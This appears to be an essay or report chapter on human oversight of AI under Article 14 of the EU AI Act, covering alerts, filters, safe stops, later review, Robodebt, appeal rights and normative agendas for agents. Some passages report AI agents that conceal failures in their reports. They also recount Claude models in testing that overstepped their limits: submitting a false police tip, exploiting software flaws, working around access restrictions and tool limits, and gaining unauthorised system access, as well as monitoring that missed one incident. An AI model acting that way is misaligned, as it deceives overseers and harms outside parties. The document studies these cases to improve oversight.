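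The drone was simulated, so nobody could get hurt. Until the last round, the AI system was right about which actions to remove. If it had greyed out the only safe action, the participants could have done nothing about it.

### Continuous watching and alerts

If people are bad at monitoring a system, software can monitor it instead and alert a person when something looks wrong. The draft European standard lists both continuous monitoring and alert-triggered intervention as types of oversight. The two types have different weaknesses under the four conditions.

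| Condition | Continuous watching | Alert-triggered intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can use all the time before the output takes effect | The person has only the time left after the alert |
| Epistemic access | The person may notice a fault that nobody anticipated | The person learns only of faults that the alert can recognise |
| Self-control | Attention declines, often within half an hour | The person can rest between alerts but needs time to understand each one |
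| Fitting intentions | Dull work makes it tempting to do something else | False alarms make it tempting to ignore the next alert |

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the others, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

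In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of such agents reported rarely looking closely at an agent's work unless something had failed. This is efficient if failures are always visible. At the benefits agency, a software crash is visible, but a refusal based on a misread payslip looks like any other refusal.

People who try to watch everything don't necessarily do better. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, specialists had 20 minutes to check how an AI system had graded 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and check there, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

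Alerts can direct people to such cases, but too many false ones slow people down. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital in the United States. About 87% of the patient-monitor alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. The more of these alarms nurses had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next one. False alarms therefore matter for the timing condition, because they can lengthen the time it takes to detect a real problem.

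The quality of the alerts also determines how many people an organisation needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system probably needed less review because it was better at identifying the cases it would get wrong. If the agency reviewed its 2,000 daily refusals at those rates, the difference would be 192 files, or a day's work for four officials.

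*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) criticises alert systems that assume "a tireless reviewer" and proposes that software estimate how overloaded the reviewer is before sending them more work. That could prevent some of the late responses in the queueing example, provided a colleague is free to take the alert. If nobody is free, the software has to delay the output or let it through.

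The choice between continuous watching and alerts depends largely on how much time remains after an alert. The Uber system detected the danger too late for an alert to help, so either someone had to watch continuously or the car had to brake by itself. An overnight hold gives the agency hours, so officials don't have to watch a list that grows by one refusal every 14 seconds. The agency can use alerts to find suspicious refusals and have an official read a random sample of the rest, which gives some chance of finding faults the alerts miss.

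### When software decides what the overseer sees

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that "natural persons", meaning human beings, be able to oversee a high-risk system. If software selects 50 of the day's 2,000 refusals for an official to read, a critic can argue that the software has overseen the other 1,950.

The wording of the article does not support a complete ban on such help. Paragraph 1 mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the legislators expected overseers to see the system through other software. All complex machines are monitored this way, and a pilot who reads the altitude from an instrument is still flying the plane. But an alert system does more than report a quantity, as an altimeter does. It selects which decisions should get a person's attention, and that selection is a large part of oversight.

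Such a filter also limits how many wrong refusals even the best overseer can catch. Suppose it selects 80% of the wrong refusals, and the official recognises 80% of those. Together they catch 64%, fewer than the 80% either would catch alone by examining every file. If the official also read every file independently of the filter, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 96% between them. The official doesn't have time for that, but the difference shows how much depends on what happens to the refusals the filter leaves out.

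The filter may share the faults of the system it checks. If both misread the same type of payslip, the official will see no alerts about it. A filter can also miss problems because its task is too narrow. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a specific task omit safety-critical signals that they would otherwise mention. A model set to look for income errors might not flag a letter in which the claimant writes that there is no food in the house. The paper warns that this failure compounds the same failure in people, because complacent people pay less attention to what the machine does.

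An AI agent often writes much of what its overseer reads. Mitchell and colleagues point to agents whose reports conceal failures and whose stated reasoning does not match what drove their actions. They also cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A separate program's log, such as a list of the files the agent changed, is better evidence than the agent's summary, though it takes longer to read.

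Oversight by natural persons is still possible with this kind of filtering if people keep control of the filter. The official should be able to open any refusal, even one without an alert, and someone at the agency should regularly measure what the filter misses and have the authority to change it. Without these powers, the official reviews only what the software selects and is in much the same position as a drone operator with one available action.

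Software can also monitor the overseer, as Uber's camera system did after the crash. Such monitoring may be the only way to know whether somebody is paying attention at a given moment. But although a camera can detect where a person is looking, it can't detect whether they understand what they see. Dissanayake and colleagues, who recorded participants' gaze, heart activity and mouse movements, warn that activity alone is not evidence that somebody has examined the work.

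### Stopping safely

A human monitor who notices a fault in time also needs a safe way to respond. Article 14 requires a stop that leaves the system "in a safe state", but some systems have no single state that is always safe.

Gaube and colleagues describe automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. A sensor measures glucose, and software adjusts the insulin pump day and night. The patient oversees the system in real time and can override a suggested dose, change the target or switch the automation off. If glucose is falling dangerously low, pausing the insulin is right. But if the pump stays off for hours, the patient can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Pausing is also a mistake if glucose only appears to be low, for instance because the patient is lying on the sensor. The patient can check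 with a finger-prick test, but this delays the decision.

A safer stop would switch off the software's adjustments but keep delivering insulin at a basic rate that the clinic had set in advance. The patient must then manage the condition by hand, and may be out of practice if the pump has done it for years. The patient usually has more time to act than a driver facing a crash, since glucose changes over minutes and hours. But the patient may be asleep, and severe low blood sugar can cause confusion or unconsciousness, so the emergency can leave the overseer unable to intervene. Pumps therefore use vibration and alarms that grow louder, and a parent or carer sometimes shares the monitoring.

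Air traffic control cannot stop either, because the aircraft are already in the air. Gaube and colleagues note that many organisations keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. Stopping the main system safely therefore means switching to a simpler one, which the organisation has to maintain and staff have to practise using. A self-driving car has a similar problem on a motorway, where stopping suddenly in a fast lane may cause the collision the stop was meant to prevent.

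AI agents often work on tasks that are dangerous to leave half finished. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases when its user presses stop, some records may end up in both and others in neither. Designers can make the agent complete or undo the current step before it halts, which makes stopping safer but slower. If the step itself is the mistake, such as deleting the wrong records, the user needs a button that interrupts it immediately.

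## Reviewing decisions after they have taken effect

Once a claimant has lost a payment because of a refusal, a stop button can't prevent the loss, but an official can still reopen the case, pay the arrears and have the software corrected. This kind of review costs little because nobody has to keep pace with the software, and most agencies already do some of it when they audit files or answer complaints. It is less clear whether an agency may count it as human oversight under the AI Act.

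### Whether a later reviewer oversees the system

Two parts of Article 14 appear at first to support reviewing decisions after they have taken effect. Overseers must be able to "reverse" an output, and there is usually little to reverse until the output has had some effect. Oversight must also be possible while the system is in use, and benefits software can be in use for years.

Baum and Laux complicate the second point, because they place periodic review outside the deployer's runtime, which is the time the system spends processing cases, but inside the provider's longer runtime. If "in use" covered only the deployer's runtime, an official who read the week's refusals on Friday evening, after the software had shut down, would not be overseeing the system. The longer period fits the article better, because paragraph 1 covers how providers must design a system for its whole working life,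 and the official's findings can change how the software handles cases the following week.

Their definition of an overseer doesn't exclude a later reviewer either, because anyone with power over the process is on the loop, even if they review a decision too late to stop it.

Some faults also become visible only after many decisions have taken effect. Suppose the software refuses 20% of claims in general but 23% of claims from single parents in the same circumstances. On a day with 100 claims from single parents, it refuses about 23 instead of 20, and chance alone often moves the number by four. An official watching the dashboard could therefore do the job perfectly every day and never see the discrimination. After 4,000 such claims, the software has refused about 920 instead of 800, a difference of 120, while chance would typically account for only about 25.

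The first objection to reviewing decisions after they take effect is that the claimant has already gone without money by the time the reviewer opens the file, and gains nothing if the agency only corrects its software.

Article 72 of the Act separately requires providers to monitor their systems after putting them on the market, by collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life and checking that it still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. A critic can also argue that Article 72 would largely repeat Article 14 if reading last month's refusals counted as oversight, and courts avoid interpretations that make a rule redundant.

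But Article 72 binds the provider, who might comply by analysing statistics without opening a claimant's file, while Article 14 concerns people at the agency, who must be able to reverse an output and stop the system. Because Article 14 is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, the provider's monitoring includes checking that oversight still works.

This answer applies only to reviewers who have some power over the decisions or the system. An official who regularly reopens wrong refusals and can have the software suspended is doing what Article 14 describes. A colleague who calculates the monthly error rate and emails it to the provider is contributing to Article 72 monitoring rather than Article 14 oversight. The draft European standard includes a category of retrospective review, which suggests that its drafters also see a place for this kind of work.

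### How far a decision can be undone

The objection about the claimant is much stronger for some decisions than for others. A decision is reversible to the extent that a later correction can put people in the position they would have been in had the decision not been made.

If a platform wrongly suspends an account but keeps its contents, a reviewer can quickly restore almost everything. EU law accepts later review in this case. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires most online platforms to give users at least six months to complain about a suspension, and the platforms must not decide those complaints by automated means alone. If police arrest the wrong person, they can release them but can't undo the night they spent in a cell, and the person's employer may already have heard about the arrest. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act therefore generally requires people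 to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

The type of decision is only a rough guide to how reversible it is, because the same output can be easy to undo for one person and nearly impossible to undo for another.

| Output | Later correction restores nearly everything | Later correction restores little |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended account | A hobbyist can't post photographs for two days | A trader can't sell during the busiest week of the year |
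| Mistaken police match | An officer checks a document and lets the person walk on | Officers arrest the person at work |
| Refusal of benefits | The claimant lives on savings until the arrears arrive | The claimant can't pay the rent and loses the home |
| Rejected job application | The recruiter reopens it while the post is vacant | Somebody else has started the job |

When an agency sends a refusal letter, it often can't tell whether the claimant can afford to wait for a later review. It could ask on the claim form whether the claimant has enough money for the next month's rent and, if not, have an official read any refusal before sending it. It could send other refusals at once and review them later.

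The speed of review matters too, because most harms become harder to undo with time. The longest a wrong refusal can stand before a reviewer corrects it is roughly:

interval between reviews + time to review + time to repair

If the agency reviews refusals every Friday, takes three days to work through the files and needs five more to make a payment, a refusal sent just after one review may stand for 15 days. The payment would then arrive in time for rent due in a month, but not for rent due in ten days. So on the most defensible reading of Article 14, later review can be the main form of oversight if corrections would come in time to restore what the person lost and somebody can also stop the system. If they would come too late, somebody needs the chance to act earlier.

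### What a sample can find

Even fast review helps only the claimants whose files someone opens. Suppose the software sends 10,000 refusals in a week, 1% of them wrong, and the agency reads a random sample of 300. The chance that all 300 are correct is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Reading the sample takes about 50 hours at ten minutes a file.

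Reviewing a sample is an efficient way to learn that the software makes mistakes, but it is a poor remedy for the people wrongly refused. The sample will contain about three of the 100 wrong refusals, and the other 97 or so claimants will get nothing from it.

The 95% figure also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. A reviewer who recognises 70% of them has only an 88% chance of finding at least one, and would need to read about 430 files to reach 95%. If the reviewer finds nothing in 300 files, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of refusals contain an error the reviewer would recognise, but such errors could still affect nearly 100 people a week.

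A sample of this size is also slow to reveal that the software is getting worse. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the reviewer should find about six errors instead of three. But even at the old rate, about one weekly sample in twelve would contain six or more errors, so a manager could reasonably dismiss the first bad week as chance.

The agency can correct many more errors if it looks for the cause of each one it finds. Suppose one of the three wrong refusals came from a type of payslip that the software misreads, and the same fault caused 60 of the week's 100 errors. The agency can search its records for every refusal based on that type of payslip and reopen them all, including those from earlier weeks. To do this, it needs records that link each refusal to the documents behind it, and it must be willing to find out how many people it owes money.

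### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt decisions were reviewed many times after they took effect, but the government acted on those reviews far too late. From 2015 the scheme compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain the gap, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

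Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and received benefits for the other half. The student's annual income was A$13,000, an average of A$500 over the year's 26 fortnights. The system would treat the student as having earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits, although the student earned nothing in that period. It would then demand money back.

People could challenge their debts before a tribunal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that the department could not prove a debt by averaging a person's income. The department did not appeal, but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt were unlikely to learn of the ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. By then it had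 claimed more than A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement with them in 2021.

The royal commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. Among other reforms, Holmes recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and bringing them to senior lawyers' attention.

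The government refunded the money it had collected, but the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. A refund comes too late for such families, even though a debt notice looks like one of the easiest decisions to reverse.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and its central fault was a policy that officials could have stopped at any time. It is therefore weak evidence that later review can't find errors, especially since the tribunal found this one. Fitting intentions was the most clearly missing of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. If an agency reverses a decision for the person who complains but keeps using the same method, it can continue to harm people who don't complain.

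### A false tip to the police

An organisation that uses AI agents may not know for weeks that there is anything to review. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them, although it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

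Anthropic discovered the tip ten weeks later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip until then, called the two-month delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached investigators, so the website's defences had limited the harm long before any reviewer at Anthropic saw it.

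The tip was one of several cases that the company published on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

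Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal. The review came too late to stop the tip, but it led Anthropic to shut down the testing process that had produced the tip, add a validation step for future tests and switch off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

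An earlier investigation illustrates why the delays are so long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which happened in January. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI models.

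Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A person reading one a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. At this scale, people can review only what software selects for them. Here the software belonged to the same family as the system under review and might share some of its blind spots.

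A legal reporting deadline doesn't necessarily shorten the delay before an incident is reported. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, counted from the day they become aware of it. The nine days between Anthropic's discovery and its message to the police would fall within that limit, and the ten weeks before the discovery would not count. A rule that sets how often a company must check for incidents would address the delay before discovery.

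### Rights to review on request

The person affected by a decision may notice an error sooner than any auditor, and often knows facts that the software lacks. Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, that person has a right to human intervention if the organisation relies on a contract or consent to make the decision by machine alone. The organisation normally has one month to respond under Article 12, and can extend that by two more if requests are complex or numerous. Article 22 does not suspend the decision in the meantime, so a correction may arrive after the harm has become permanent.

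The American states of Colorado and California have written comparable rules, due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado's law gives people a right to request "meaningful human review and reconsideration" after an automated tool has contributed to an adverse decision (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The organisation must explain the tool's role within 30 days of the decision. People can also have incorrect personal data corrected. Colorado's law covers public benefits, but California's rules do not, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

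The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* could still apply to an organisation that has an official approve each refusal, because it applies whenever the tool's output has more than a trivial influence on the decision and affects the outcome. But it excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. That exclusion could matter a great deal if officials decide claims from a summary and seldom open the file.

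The right to a review also applies only as far as the review is "commercially reasonable", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the law for exempting many industries and for letting only the state's attorney general enforce it. A person who asks for a review and gets no answer therefore can't sue under the law.

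The law's start date may still change. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the law. The attorney general's October draft rules kept the January date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules, a grace period or a staged start.

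California lets a business involve a person either before a decision is made or afterwards, on appeal. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the state's rules apply only if a tool makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the tool's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business that decides without such a person must generally either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Some hiring and admissions tools are exempt if they work as intended without unlawful discrimination.

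California thus lets businesses choose between involving a human before a decision and offering human review afterwards. Later review is reasonable for a rejected loan application that the lender can reopen the following week, but it is harder to defend when a rejected tenant needs housing within days.

### How often people ask, and how often they win

There are few statistics on the use of Article 22(3), and none yet on the state rules, which are too new. The best available comparison is American health insurance, where people have long been able to appeal decisions and researchers count the results. Staff as well as software make these decisions, so the figures are evidence about appeals rather than about AI.

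KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government funds mainly for older people. In 2023 the insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed roughly 306,000 decisions, just under a tenth of all denials.

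The share of denials that were wrong may be lower than the four-in-five success rate of appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and a doctor may win by sending a document that was missing the first time. But if even one in ten of the denials that nobody appealed was wrong, about 283,000 patients went without a correction they should have had.

Appeals were much rarer in the plans Americans buy on the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that customers there appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Some people presumably don't know they can appeal, and others are too ill or busy. Many of these denials also concern bills for treatment the patient has already had, so the patient may have less at stake.

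A benefits agency that reviews refusals only on request would therefore probably miss most of the wrong ones. It could check by drawing its random sample from uncontested refusals. If 1% of those turn out to be wrong, the lack of a challenge is a fairly good sign that a refusal was sound. If 10% are wrong, the agency has been relying on claimants to find its mistakes, and most of the people it wrongly refused haven't contested the decision.

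## Setting limits before the system acts

In anticipatory oversight, a person sets limits before the system acts and revises them later. Someone who reviews last week's refusals, or watches today's go out, is instead reacting to what the system has already produced. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can oversee AI agents effectively without anticipatory oversight.

### Why reacting may not be enough

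The main example is a secretary agent, an AI that handles correspondence for the lead of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on anything that needs the lead's attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, spending one minute checking each item would take the lead more than five hours of an eight-hour day.

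Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a slot already taken, a request from a stranger or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators already have the slots. Suppose 20 students and 20 other people ask for a meeting, and the agent declines 14 of the students and 4 of the others. The lead could defend any one of the 14 refusals, but would never have agreed to their combined effect, which is to leave most of the students without supervision.

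The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deploy an AI agent so that it can act without their approval at each step.
2. Checking every action closely enough to matter would remove that benefit.
3. Checking patterns afterwards keeps the benefit, but some harm builds up from actions that are each acceptable, and the pattern becomes visible only once the harm has happened.
4. So checking what an agent has done, whether action by action or in bulk, is not enough for effective oversight.
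5. A person can also shape what an agent does by setting the conditions under which it acts.
6. So effective oversight of agents has to include control exercised beforehand.

The second premise doesn't hold for every kind of approval. A user can let an agent work freely and approve only its irreversible actions, which may be few. But this approach would not have helped the students, because no single refusal looked important enough to send to the lead.

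More frequent checks can reveal a bad pattern sooner. If the lead read the list of refusals every evening, the students might lose a day instead of a week. Software could also count refusals continuously and raise an alert. But 18 refusals out of 40 requests looks unremarkable, and the problem appears only if someone has decided to count students separately. The best reason to accept the conclusion is that nobody can recognise a bad pattern without some prior idea of a good one.

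The example is weaker evidence that limits set in advance prevent such harm. The lead had never written down that supervision comes before press requests, and discovered the omission by reviewing what the agent had done. A new limit could only stop the problem from happening again. Baum and colleagues present anticipatory oversight as a complement to real-time monitoring and later review, which they group together as reactive oversight.

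Some software developers already do something similar with AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies "a priori control" as one of four forms of oversight among the developers it studied, which means giving an agent instructions and limits before handing over a task. One developer updated a list of things the agent must never delete, while others relied on the default settings. Gaube and colleagues also suggest that systems of many agents may need guardrails before deployment, because overseeing them in real time may be infeasible. But Baum, Langer and Laux all contributed to their framework, so it is not independent support.

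### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call the person who delegates work to an agent the principal. The principal sets out the terms of the delegation in a normative agenda, a written statement that the agent can follow and the principal can later inspect, justify and revise.

The idea comes partly from management. A manager who delegates a complex task sets goals and limits beforehand and judges the result afterwards, without stepping in during the work. This works with a human secretary partly because the secretary learns from colleagues what the boss cares about, and can ask when unsure. Baum and colleagues think that AI agents have no reliable equivalent, so the principal has to write out what matters. A current language model can probably guess that professors should see their students, and can explain why. But an agent that explains this correctly in conversation may still decline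 the next student who asks for a meeting.

An agenda has four kinds of content. The examples for the benefits agency, and some of those for the secretary agent, are invented.

| Content | Secretary agent | An agent at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what the agent should pursue, and which aim has priority | Keep the diary workable, with supervision ahead of press requests | Collect missing documents and decide simple claims |
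| Authorisation boundaries: what it may and may not do | May decline meetings with strangers, but may not send out unpublished manuscripts | May write to claimants and employers, but may not refuse a claim on medical grounds |
| Considerations: values and commitments for cases that the rules don't settle | Students depend on the lead more than journalists do | Delay does more harm to a claimant without savings |
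| Escalation triggers: when it must hand back to a person | It is about to decline the same student twice in a row | Refusals in one district double, or a claimant mentions eviction |

Escalation triggers determine when a person has to step in, which connects the agenda to real-time monitoring. With the trigger in the table, the lead would learn about a neglected student after one refusal instead of a week of refusals.

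Many of the agenda's entries come from the principal's roles. A supervisor has duties to students, an employee must follow the university's confidentiality rules, and someone with a research grant has obligations to the funder. When roles conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report, the agenda must either specify which comes first or send the question to the lead.

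Baum and colleagues want the agenda to include the considerations behind the rules as well as the rules themselves, because nobody can list every exception to a rule. Suppose the agent normally declines unsolicited press requests, and one comes from a long-standing collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. The reason for declining no longer applies, but an agent given only the rule will decline anyway. Philosophers call reasoning from such rules defeasible, because a further fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound without it.

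Writing an agenda changes nothing unless something makes the agent follow it. They describe three kinds of mechanism, which they expect to work together:

- Alignment: training makes the agent itself responsive to the agenda. If the agenda states that manuscripts are confidential, the agent doesn't send them.
- Internal containment: features of the system's own decision process restrict what the agent can do, for example a separate module that blocks actions outside the agenda.
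- External containment: something outside the agent limits it, such as a mail server that refuses attachments from the manuscripts folder.

The mail server is probably the hardest of the three to bypass but also the crudest, since it would stop the agent from sending a co-author their own manuscript. An agent that acts on the reason for confidentiality could allow that email, but it could also make an exception that the lead would reject.

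### Running, inspecting and revising

The principal writes the agenda, the agent acts under it, and the principal inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more detailed and better tested. The principal may also test a draft on simulated cases before the agent handles real ones.

Inspection can reveal a commitment that the principal held but never wrote down, as with the students. It can also reveal cases where two considerations conflicted and the agenda gave neither priority. Other people may object to the agent's actions for reasons the principal hadn't considered, and a student who has lost three meetings is likely to notice the problem before the lead does.

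The cycle repeats at different intervals. An agent may flag a doubtful action during a task, the principal may read its finished work each evening, and a larger group may look for patterns every few months. A change of job or a new funder calls for a more thorough rewrite.

For this to work, the system has to meet three demands:

- Articulability: the principal can express reasons and their exceptions in a form that the system preserves. A system that reduces them to a closed list of rules fails, even if the agent behaves well case by case.
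- Inspectability: the system keeps enough of a record for a person to compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, across many actions as well as one at a time. A million justifications that no human can read don't meet this demand, even if every one is correct.
- Modifiability: a revision reaches the running system quickly and reliably, without a full round of retraining. If the lead reserves two hours a week for students on Friday evening, the agent should apply the change on Monday.

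An agent can meet all three demands and still be badly overseen if the principal writes a poor agenda or never reads the records. Baum and colleagues hold the principal responsible for a careless agenda or a skipped inspection, and the provider responsible if the system can't adopt a reasonable agenda or adopts it but doesn't follow it.

### Tracking people's reasons

The philosophical basis is a theory of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and be in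 a position to take moral responsibility for it.

They argue that being in the loop is not enough for control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but lacks both the information and the options to control anything. Their theory also allows a person to control a system without taking part in each decision, so it suits anticipatory oversight.

Tracking requires more than good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A secretary agent, similarly, may treat students well for a month only because few of them asked at short notice. Tracking also depends on what the agent would have done if the facts, or the lead's reasons, had been different.

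*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) distinguishes reasons by how closely they bear on an action. A near reason, such as a pedestrian in the road, bears on whether to brake now. A distant one, such as the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly, bears on the whole journey. A car can respond perfectly to every near reason and still fail to follow the plan. The secretary agent fails in the same way when it finds a good reason for each refusal but neglects the lead's commitment to teaching. Baum and colleagues see the agenda as a way to put distant reasons into a form an agent can track.

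Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also warn that if following someone's general plans were enough for control, people could count as in control while "holding very loose reins", with processes they don't understand between the plan and the action. In anticipatory oversight, a principal who writes an agenda and never looks at the results is in this position. Inspecting the results gives the principal tighter control, but how much depends on how often somebody does it.

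Philosophers also disagree about which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that it should track normative reasons, the considerations that actually count for or against an action, regardless of what motivates the person in charge. For example, a lead who finds journalists more interesting than students still has reason to supervise the students. But on many versions of consequentialism, everyone has the same normative reasons, so tracking them doesn't identify any particular person as responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to the principal because of the principal's roles. The duty to supervise these students belongs to the lead, even if everyone has reason to want students taught well.

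### Answering for harm nobody foresaw

Suppose the lead writes a sensible agenda and inspects the records carefully, but the agent exposes a confidential draft in a way that no earlier case suggested. The lead neither foresaw nor controlled the exposure. On many theories of responsibility, nobody is then responsible for the harm, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that many people are usually responsible for such harm. Kiener starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. Most people would be appalled if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck and walked away. Kiener concludes that the driver has to answer to the parents. On this view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

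Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't depend on fault. To answer means to give one's reasons and acknowledge one's part, which may take only a sentence. A driver who took due care can answer without deserving blame. Strict liability in law differs in that it can make someone pay compensation regardless of the care they took.

David Shoemaker objects that the driver has nothing to answer for. On his influential account of answerability, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and an accident that better judgement would not have prevented doesn't reflect it. Shoemaker adds that a person must have had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity because the child appeared too late.

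Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to reasons, but argues that this opportunity can come before the last moment. The driver could respond earlier to the reasons against hitting pedestrians, by checking the brakes and keeping to a safe speed. Baum and colleagues apply this reply to agents. They argue that the principal can take precautions when writing and revising the agenda, and so remains answerable for harm that no single inspection could have caught.

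The reply shows that the driver had an opportunity, but a follower of Shoemaker can say that the driver used it well and now has a duty of decency towards the parents, not responsibility for the death. In answer, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason we fail to satisfy doesn't disappear but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. When precautions fail to protect the child, the next best thing includes giving the parents an account. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. For oversight, the two views may differ little in practice, since both can support giving the person harmed an explanation.

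If the agent ignored a clear boundary, the provider must answer for it as well as the principal, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. This is fairer than blaming only the last person to operate the system. But Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, so a claimant could receive several honest explanations without being compensated.

Their account of responsibility also leaves out cases in which the principal is an institution or several people share the role. Most organisations that use high-risk AI, including the benefits agency, fit one of these cases. An agency could name one official as the principal, but that official might have to write an agenda around targets set by a minister.

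### The match with Article 14(4)

Baum and colleagues claim that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, and they match their demands to the abilities listed in paragraph 4.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | Match proposed by Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Inspectability |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | None |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Articulability |
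| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | Modifiability, with alignment and containment |
| (e) Intervene in the system or stop it | Modifiability, with alignment and containment |

The article applies only to high-risk systems, and an agent that manages a diary would rarely be one. The benefits agency's agent, which collects documents and decides claims, is a better test case.

Point (a) is the closest match, since it requires overseers to be able to detect "unexpected performance", which in an agent may show only across many actions. An official who can compare a month of decisions with the agenda is well placed to notice it. But an official who looks only once a month will notice it late, and nobody can learn what the system can and cannot do from records alone.

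The lack of a match for point (b) matters because officials who inspect the agent's decisions are also prone to automation bias. If they read the agent's justification for each refusal, a fluent one may persuade them that the agent followed the agenda when it didn't. An agency could reduce this risk by having officials judge some files before they see the agent's reasons, although that technique has failed in at least one experiment.

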